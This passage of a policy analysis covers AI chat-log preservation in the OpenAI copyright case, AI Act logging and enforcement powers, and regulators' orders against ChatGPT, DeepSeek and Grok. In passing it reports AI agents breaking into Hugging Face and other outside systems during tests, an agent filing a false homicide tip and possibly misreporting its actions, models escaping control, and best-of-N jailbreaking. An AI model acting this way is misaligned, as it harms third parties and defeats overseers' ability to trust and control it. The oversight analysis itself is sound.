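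On 3 June OpenAI (2025) asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to cancel the order. It already held tens of billions of chats, and said both sides had long accepted that they would have to work from a sample. It argued that the publishers had no evidence of ordinary users reading articles through ChatGPT, let alone deleting their chats to hide it. It read the publishers' own figures as showing that at least 99.994% of the extra data would be irrelevant to their claims. It also said that full compliance would take months of engineering and break a promise to people who had confided in ChatGPT about their relationships or a relative's illness.

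Wang was concerned that a sample of the surviving chats might be biased. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the chats OpenAI kept reproduced an article, that one in 1,000 of the deleted chats did, and that users deleted a tenth of all chats. The rate across all chats would then be almost twice the rate in the surviving ones. Stein upheld the order on 26 June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had infringed copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

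That inference is reasonable, but it justifies much less than Wang ordered. To learn whether deleted chats differed from the rest, the parties needed only a random sample of them. People delete so many chats that one in a thousand would probably have been plenty. Three days after the order, Wang invited proposals for such a comparison (Wang, 2025, *Order*). She later endorsed one from OpenAI but left the full order in force in the meantime.

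She also kept the order in force for API records, where the argument for it was weakest. Under its standard policy, OpenAI deletes those records automatically after 30 days, and customers cannot select particular ones to delete.

OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving the records of accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed, most of which appear to be news sites.

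### The 20 million conversations

The publishers needed a separate production order to read the preserved chats. They first asked for 120 million chats and then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI later offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. A search would have found copied articles, but the publishers also needed the other chats to work out how common copying was.

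OpenAI argued its case publicly in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (OpenAI, 2025). The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy objection a pretext in a letter to the court the same day. Stein held that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

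Removing names reduces the risk to users but doesn't eliminate it, because what people write can identify them. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters from The New York Times identified one of the users from her searches. The publishers' lawyers had no comparable reason to identify anyone, and the court did not let them publish the chats, but if the chats had leaked, someone could have identified users in the same way.

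OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the sample it delivered in December 2025, over a thousand per chat by Wang's estimate. She called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. In March she ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, from before it had installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these chats as "recently discovered".

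OpenAI and the news organisations suing it disagree about whether it obeyed the preservation order. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it had taken the steps immediately available and was saving the text of consumer and API exchanges. In a motion for sanctions on 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that deletions had continued and that OpenAI had to replace more than a million chats in the sample as a result. They also alleged that OpenAI already had 78 million de-identified chats while it was telling the court how hard it would be to prepare 20 million. OpenAI answered in August that the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

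If the allegation about the 78 million chats is true, it matters beyond copyright because a regulator that wants logs also has to rely on the company's description of what its systems can store and search.

### How a court's order differs from a regulator's

Wang's order was binding, but she made it to protect evidence in a private dispute. Her power came from the rules of civil procedure and the court's own authority over the parties, and she did not have to find that ChatGPT was dangerous. The penalties also relate to the lawsuit, in which the publishers have asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample in its defence and to tell the jury that billions of chats are missing.

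OpenAI could object to Wang and then to Stein, and got reasoned answers from both within weeks. Anthropic had no such process when Commerce restricted Fable 5. But OpenAI's users had almost no say. When someone who objected to the order asked to intervene, Wang denied the request on procedural grounds, so users had to depend on OpenAI to argue for their privacy. The two sides could also agree to end the duty to keep the logs, because it existed for the publishers' benefit. A regulator, by contrast, is supposed to consider people outside the dispute, though it may do so badly.

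### The Commission's order on Grok

On 8 January 2026 the European Commission ordered Elon Musk's platform X to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year. Grok had been producing sexual images of minors. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation but wanted the documents preserved in case it needed them (The Brussels Times, *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*). The new order extended a 2025 order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content (GDN Online, *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*).

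The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, as CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* notes. The Act lets it require a large platform to retain documents needed to judge compliance, and fine the platform up to 1% of its annual turnover if it fails to. X could challenge such a decision in the EU's courts.

Internal documents can contain evidence that chat logs lack. For example, logs might show how many illegal images Grok produced, while emails and test results might show whether X's staff had expected them and what they decided to do. An order for internal documents also usually exposes less of users' private information, since employees wrote most of the documents.

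### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the systems work in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, the same minimum that China's Cybersecurity Law sets for network logs. Authorities can request access to the logs, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

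These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The duties apply to high-risk uses, such as a company using Claude to rank job applicants. They do not cover most conversations with a general-purpose model, such as a student planning an essay. The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the input that led to a match. It leaves most of the contents open for other uses, so the company ranking applicants might be able to log times, errors and scores without storing a second copy of every CV.

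### Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable 5

Starting on 9 June 2026, Anthropic on its own initiative kept Fable 5 prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered the model. Consumers were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their chats, but many businesses had contracts under which it kept nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the new rule overrode those contracts for Fable 5 traffic, with no way to opt out. These customers could keep zero retention only by using other models.

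The rule exists because some attacks cannot be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets through. A filter that checks each prompt and then discards it cannot detect the pattern. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) says that staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, that a small group may review flagged ones, and that a tamper-proof log records each review.

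*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses objected anyway, particularly those handling sensitive information. Anthropic responded in September with a new system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

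Warning the customer should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model, since the warning goes to the suspect. Real-time filters still apply to everyone, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company can withdraw the zero-retention option that it is offering eligible customers until the new system is ready. Until then, though, Anthropic has no stored record of those customers' traffic to search for patterns.

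### Deletion as a legal duty and a contract term

If a user in Germany deleted a chat in June 2025, European data-protection law generally gave her a right to have it erased unless the data was needed for legal claims. OpenAI could have relied on that exception, although it is hard to call her chat necessary if nearly all the saved data was irrelevant. An American court order does not count as a legal obligation under European law, so OpenAI could not rely on Wang's order alone. OpenAI addressed the question on its website by saying it had to "follow the law", without saying whether the order violated European rules. Her chat would have stayed in storage until the October agreement released OpenAI from keeping it.

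The AI Act avoids a direct conflict with data-protection law by requiring companies to keep logs for at least six months unless that law provides otherwise. Companies have to decide when this exception applies, and they could be fined for deleting logs too early or keeping too much data.

A zero-retention contract protects customers better than a promise to delete later, because a preservation order cannot reach data that a company never stored. For this reason, Wang's order did not affect OpenAI's zero-retention customers. A similar order could turn a 30-day log into an indefinite one, and Anthropic's policy makes an exception for data it must keep by law. The change from zero days to 30 therefore creates a risk that a law firm's privileged documents will be kept indefinitely. If the firm stores the data itself, it can at least contest a demand directly.

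Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, made a related criticism of OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, saying that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. This is a little unfair, since many users want to return to old chats. But OpenAI could keep fewer chats by default, which would leave less for courts to demand.

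### What logs can show about an agent

A complete log of the visa-form incident would include Anthropic's instructions, the pages the model opened and everything it typed into the real form. An investigator could use it to check whether the model had noted that the form was real and whether it had then misreported what it did. That would help show whether the model had deceived its developer, which can make an incident reportable in California.

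The developer's log cannot show everything that happened in the outside system. Anthropic could find the false homicide tip in its own records, but only the Philadelphia police could establish what happened to it after it arrived. After a break-in, investigators also need both sets of records because an agent that controls a server may be able to erase the server's logs, while the developer still has a copy of the commands.

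If a customer runs an agent on its own computers, the provider sees less. It receives the model's requests to use a tool and whatever results the customer's software sends back, but it cannot confirm what the software did. Logs also cannot fully explain why a model acted. Models sometimes write out their reasoning, but that text can omit what influenced them, so deceit is possible even when the log doesn't mention it.

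The retention period matters too. Anthropic discovered the homicide tip more than two months after the model sent it. If the company had kept its internal test records for only 30 days, the record of the tip would have been deleted by then. If a customer's agent sent a similar tip, Anthropic's record of it might be deleted before anyone complained, unless an automated system flagged it within the month. Six months of logs would have covered both the tip and the first visa form in May, but the AI Act would not have required them, because filling in web forms does not by itself make a model a high-risk system.

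## The European Union's power to inspect, restrict and recall models

The EU AI Act's logging duties begin in December 2027, but its rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model, order it off the European market and fine its developer. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work.

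### Which models the rules cover

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the model's training data. The AI Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

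Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Engineers often estimate the number of operations by multiplying a model's parameters by the tokens (fragments of words) in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk. Developers of open models above the threshold have the same duties, whereas the White House's testing framework exempts open models.

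Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to:

- evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It does not clearly cover a break-in at another company. Under the code of practice, a voluntary document that outside experts drafted for the Commission, developers should also report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of learning about them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually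 Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories and describes Meta as the most prominent company that refused to sign.

Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

### From an alert to a recall

Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the Act set out the Commission's main powers, which are listed below in order of severity.

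| Step | When the Commission may take it | What it can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Its scientific panel, a group of independent experts, suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU | Nothing by itself, but an alert can lead to an evaluation |
| Structured dialogue | Optional, before any of the steps below | An account of the developer's tests and safeguards |
| Information request (Article 91) | It wants to check compliance | Documents and any other information needed for the check |
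| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information was insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | Access to the model, including source code |
| Measures (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Compliance, mitigation of a risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |

Developers can be fined for refusing what these articles call a "request". An information request is itself a binding order. It must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

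An evaluation can examine a model much more deeply than the audits in the White House accord. A procedural regulation of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the Commission's evaluators do, presumably so that the developer can't learn the tests and prepare for them.

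The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must consider whether they had contracts with any developer during the previous year or longer. This could be awkward because METR and Apollo Research, which know frontier models well, have agreements with the companies the Commission might want them to examine.

Before August the Commission could only ask for access. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. During those months, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the powers starting in August would ensure access "if needed", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

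Christoph describes these powers as designed to escalate in sequence, but the Act's wording doesn't always require the Commission to follow that order. The Commission must evaluate a model before it can demand mitigation of a systemic risk. Article 93 sets no such condition for a restriction or recall, the harshest measures, although general EU law would still require the measure to be proportionate.

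Article 93 lets the Commission demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover paperwork, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but oddly not with Article 55, which covers risk assessment. The Commission could fine a developer for a poor risk assessment, but to make the developer address the risk, it would apparently have to either evaluate the model first or restrict it.

A developer can avoid most of this by offering commitments during the dialogue. The Commission can then make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic made a similar bargain with Lutnick in June, but Lutnick could reimpose his controls whenever circumstances changed. The Commission can also reopen a case, but the regulation lists grounds for doing so, such as broken commitments, misleading information or a significant change in the model's risks.

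For a hosted model, a recall would mean closing access for users in the EU, and the developer could carry on serving everyone else.

### Hearings, fines and judges

Article 94 takes its procedural rights from the EU's general law on product safety checks. An authority must give the company its exact reasons and tell it how to appeal. The authority must also normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond before acting, but in an emergency it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

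The Commission must follow more steps before it can fine a developer. It must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The developer can then see the documents behind the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Generally, only outside lawyers and technical experts whom the developer names in advance may read the unredacted file.

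Article 101 caps a fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the cap is €1.2 billion. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The fine would depend on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the Commission would have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. By comparison, California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

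The choice of year could greatly change the cap for a fast-growing company. If the Commission had to use turnover from a year earlier, and that was €10 billion, the cap would fall to €300 million. In competition cases, the EU courts generally use turnover from the year before the decision, not the year before the breach.

The same 3% cap applies to a company that withholds information. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% for this, which would be €400 million in this example, but the official text of Article 101 has no such tier.

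The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company could also ask the EU courts to annul an order restricting its model. The order would stay in force during the case unless a judge suspended it, and the judges would review whether it was lawful but not reassess how dangerous the model was. This is still much more judicial review than Anthropic could have expected in June, because American law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

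### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission faced its first challenge just before its powers took effect. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. At the end of the month Anthropic said its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. On 31 July Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies, Foo of Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

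OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU policy. In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, did not name the companies.

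*KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information about the attacks from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Also on 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting about models that escape their developers' control. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said the first requests covered security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

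The Commission later said its questions included how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions from a report by the news outlet Rapporteur.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it might open that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had not announced any proceedings, and opening them would not mean that either company had broken the law.

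### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. Both incidents happened during tests, so in October legal experts questioned whether the Act covered them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times also found it unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face attack.

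A developer could argue that a test still counts as a test when something goes wrong. Article 2 makes no exception for accidents, and legislators wanted laboratories to be able to experiment before taking on the legal duties that come with a product. On this reading, the victims of an escape would still have some protection, because the Act leaves other EU law in force during research. Hugging Face, for example, could rely on computer-crime or negligence law.

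The Commission's argument would probably concern what the developer did before the test rather than the test itself. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this because it requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", a word that would have little effect if the Act covered nothing before release.

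The Commission's 2025 guidelines also help its case. Under them, a model's life begins at the start of its main training run, and later versions that the same developer builds from that run count as the same model. If OpenAI's agents ran on a new version of a model it already sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market. If they ran on an entirely new model, this argument would be much weaker, at least until OpenAI released that model. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could reject this approach.

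The Act might also apply through its rule that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions." That rule fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because the Act defines such testing as something a developer sets out to do, and nobody at OpenAI planned a test on Hugging Face's servers.

The false homicide tip from July would be an easier case. Anthropic deliberately let Claude Haiku 4.5 act on live web pages, and it had been selling the model since 2025, so neither part of the exemption fits well. The Commission would still have to show that such a small model poses systemic risk.

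If an unreleased model escapes, the exemption probably protects its developer from a fine for the escape alone. It is less likely to protect a developer whose released models share the same weaknesses and who never assessed them properly. The Commission can also investigate before it is settled whether the exemption applies. Article 91 lets it request whatever it needs to assess compliance, and it cannot tell whether a developer is exempt until it knows which models were running and whether they were already on sale. A company that refused to answer because it considered itself exempt would risk a fine for refusing.

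OpenAI and Anthropic may have a separate defence based on timing. The July incidents happened before the Commission's power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026, and EU law restricts retroactive penalties. The Commission could reply that the duties had already applied for a year, and that any failure to assess risks adequately continued after 2 August.

### What the code of practice adds

Both companies signed the code of practice, which asks them to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, so if the Act exempts a test, a company that ignores the code during that test breaks its commitment but does not infringe the Act.

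Once the Act applies, signatories can use the code to show that they comply, and the Commission can use it as a detailed standard for judging their conduct. Article 101 requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so a company that kept them could expect a smaller one. If a signatory skipped its risk assessments, it would find it hard to claim that it did not know what was expected.

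Christoph notes that the Commission has promised more trust to signatories of its code of practice and told other developers to expect more information requests. That is a mild penalty for staying out of a voluntary scheme, but the scheme has an advantage over the White House's approach to trusted partners because Meta can read the code of practice and see what signing would involve.

### Fairness and speed

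The European process is fairer to developers than Lutnick's letter, which came without reasons or a hearing. The Commission has to explain its requests, and the developer can respond to the evidence before the Commission fines it, then challenge the result in court. The public benefits less, because the Commission has not published its requests or the companies' replies.

The EU has also moved much more slowly than the US. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 one day after Amazon's chief executive raised the jailbreak with the White House, and lifted the controls eighteen days later. By 4 December, the Commission had been in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic for 126 days and had only asked questions. An investigation could take years. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. If the AI cases took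 as long, any fines would come in late 2028, when the companies would probably have replaced the models several times.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission. Fable 5 was in public use when Lutnick acted, so a restriction could stop people from exploiting the jailbreak that day. The July attacks were over before the Commission had any enforcement powers, and withdrawing a product would not have undone them. But the risk remained, because Anthropic's tests stayed connected to the live internet until October, and most of the visa forms date from August. An early demand to keep test agents off the live internet might have prevented some of the later incidents.

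The Commission could also move much faster. Its July regulation lets it impose interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if the matter is urgent and risks serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. Such measures would be closer to Lutnick's letter, because the developer might get a hearing only afterwards, though it could still go to court.

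In the Fable 5 case, the Commission would have needed more than Amazon's jailbreak to act. A single bypass does not show that a developer failed to assess its risks, and Anthropic had disclosed the AISI's jailbreaks when it released the model. A developer could also challenge the power itself. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, and a developer could argue that the AI Act authorised the Commission to write only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, not to give itself the power to ban a product.

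Staffing limits the Commission's speed too. Its enforcement unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to The Next Web. The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission also faces political pressure. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, so a case against two more American companies could be costly for Europe.

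Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November, several advocacy groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

None of them needs to ask for weaker developer rights in order to speed up the process. The 21-day reply period does not start until the Commission issues preliminary findings, and it had issued none by early December. The delay so far has come from gathering information and deciding whether to open a case.

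## Regulators' orders against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

National regulators gave orders to chatbot companies for years before the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used privacy law to restrict ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025. In January 2026 authorities on three continents acted against Grok, the xAI chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, mostly under laws about online content.

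### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. The Garante opened an inquiry, and on 30 March its president issued an urgent order against OpenAI.

*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four main grounds for the order, none of which was the bug. They were that OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data, that it had no proper legal basis for training models on the data, that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms barred children under 13.

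The Garante acted under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets an authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The order restricted the use of data and did not ban the chatbot itself, but OpenAI could hardly serve users in Italy without processing their data, so it blocked them.

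### The nine conditions

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April and asked it to lift the restriction. Six days later, the Garante offered in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met the first seven of nine conditions. The table groups all nine by subject.

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline in 2023 | What this changed |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it trains models on personal data, and show users the notice before they sign up | 30 April | Notices |
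| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Legal paperwork |
| Let people object to the use of their data, including people who had never used ChatGPT | 30 April | Controls, and the data for later training |
| Let people have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased | 30 April | Controls, and possibly the model's answers |
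| Ask users in Italy for their age | 30 April | Controls |
| Plan a proper age check | 31 May, with the check starting by 30 September | Controls |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Notices |

This was an early mandated patch, but nearly all of the changes were to the service around the model. No condition required OpenAI to retrain GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

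The condition on false information came closest to requiring a change to the model, and OpenAI did not fully meet it. A language model has no separate entry for each person that an engineer can edit, so correcting a wrong birth date is difficult. OpenAI told the Garante on 28 April that it was still researching how to make corrections. In the meantime, people could ask for deletion by email or through a form.

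The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned to Italy that day with most of the measures in place. It had been unavailable there for 29 days. OpenAI made these changes within 17 days of receiving a written list and reported on them point by point, so the order almost certainly caused them.

OpenAI had more difficulty with the last two conditions. For the campaign, it offered a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and advertisements in two papers. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it, and in June said the plans fell short of expectations.

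In September, OpenAI chose an outside company, Yoti, to check users' ages. One of Yoti's methods estimates age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). A 12-year-old could easily pass for 13 under that method. The first age gate was weaker still, because a child only had to type a false date of birth.

### The fine and the Court of Rome

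The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, mainly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open about it (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). It also ordered OpenAI to run a new media campaign.

The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The annulment also cancelled the campaign order. The court decided only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains.

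The case depended on the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the bug occurred, so any national authority could act. It had an establishment in Ireland by the time the Garante issued the fine.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* argues that the ruling exposes a structural weakness in European privacy enforcement. The criticism has some merit, because a company under investigation could escape a national fine by opening an office in another member state before the decision. But the one-stop shop exists for a good reason, to spare companies from answering to more than two dozen authorities about the same conduct. Italy also got most of what it had asked for in April 2023, even though it lost the fine, because OpenAI had added the notices and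 controls almost three years before the ruling.

### DeepSeek and the reach of European law

On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they trained models on it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

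DeepSeek's legal argument was weak. The GDPR covers companies with no office in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there, even for free. A foreign website doesn't meet that test just because Italians can open it, but DeepSeek's app had been available in Apple's and Google's Italian stores until the day before the order.

The Garante's orders were harder to enforce against DeepSeek than against OpenAI. OpenAI wanted to return to Italy and blocked its own service there while it negotiated. DeepSeek's website stayed reachable from Italy after the order, and the Garante would have struggled to collect a fine from a company with no European assets. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, so Italians could run it on their own computers without sending data to China. An order about data processing did not affect that use.

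DeepSeek, which had earlier rejected Italian law, made binding commitments to Italy's competition authority to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can generate false information. The authority then closed its consumer-protection case in January 2026.

### What Grok produced, and what governments demanded

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and the results appeared as public replies. The research group AI Forensics found that 53% of the images it studied from the last week of the year showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a sample-based estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. It also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

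At first X put the responsibility on users. Its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Parkin (2026), in *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom*, noted on 5 January that Grok had posted that it was "urgently fixing" lapses in its safeguards, though a chatbot's reply is poor evidence of what its developer is doing.

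| Authority and date | Power | Demand | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry, 2 January | Information Technology Act and its 2021 rules | Remove illegal images, review Grok's safeguards and report back | 72 hours, later extended to 7 January |
| Malaysia's communications regulator, notices on 3 and 8 January, block on 11 January | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Install effective technical safeguards | Block to last until X did so |
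| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, letter on 5 January, investigation from 12 January | Online Safety Act 2023 | Explain how X was protecting British users | 9 January for the letter |
| Indonesia's communications ministry, block on 10 January | 2020 regulation on online services | Explain the images and prevent more | None announced |
| California's attorney general, letter on 16 January | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business practices | Stop making and distributing the images | At once, with proof of action within five days |
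| European Commission, formal proceedings on 26 January | Digital Services Act | None yet; the Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks | None |

The penalties also varied. India threatened to remove X's immunity from liability for its users' posts, which could have exposed the company to many lawsuits. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok without first going to court. California's attorney general, by contrast, would have had to sue to enforce the laws cited in the state's letter.

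Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission can fine X up to 6% of its turnover. Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X* notes that the Commission may also impose interim measures if X makes no meaningful changes. The Commission had already ordered X to keep its documents about Grok.

### What X changed, and when

On 9 January X limited the public Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers, although people could still make images for free in the separate Grok app. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. According to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*, this applied to the public account and to users worldwide. X also promised to block users from generating such images where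 they are illegal.

The first change came on 9 January, the day Ofcom's deadline expired. India, Malaysia, Ofcom and the Commission had all contacted X by then, but Indonesia and Malaysia had not yet blocked Grok, so the blocks did not cause the change. The second change followed both blocks and the opening of Ofcom's investigation. California's letter and the Commission's formal proceedings came later, so they could have influenced the second change only if X expected them.

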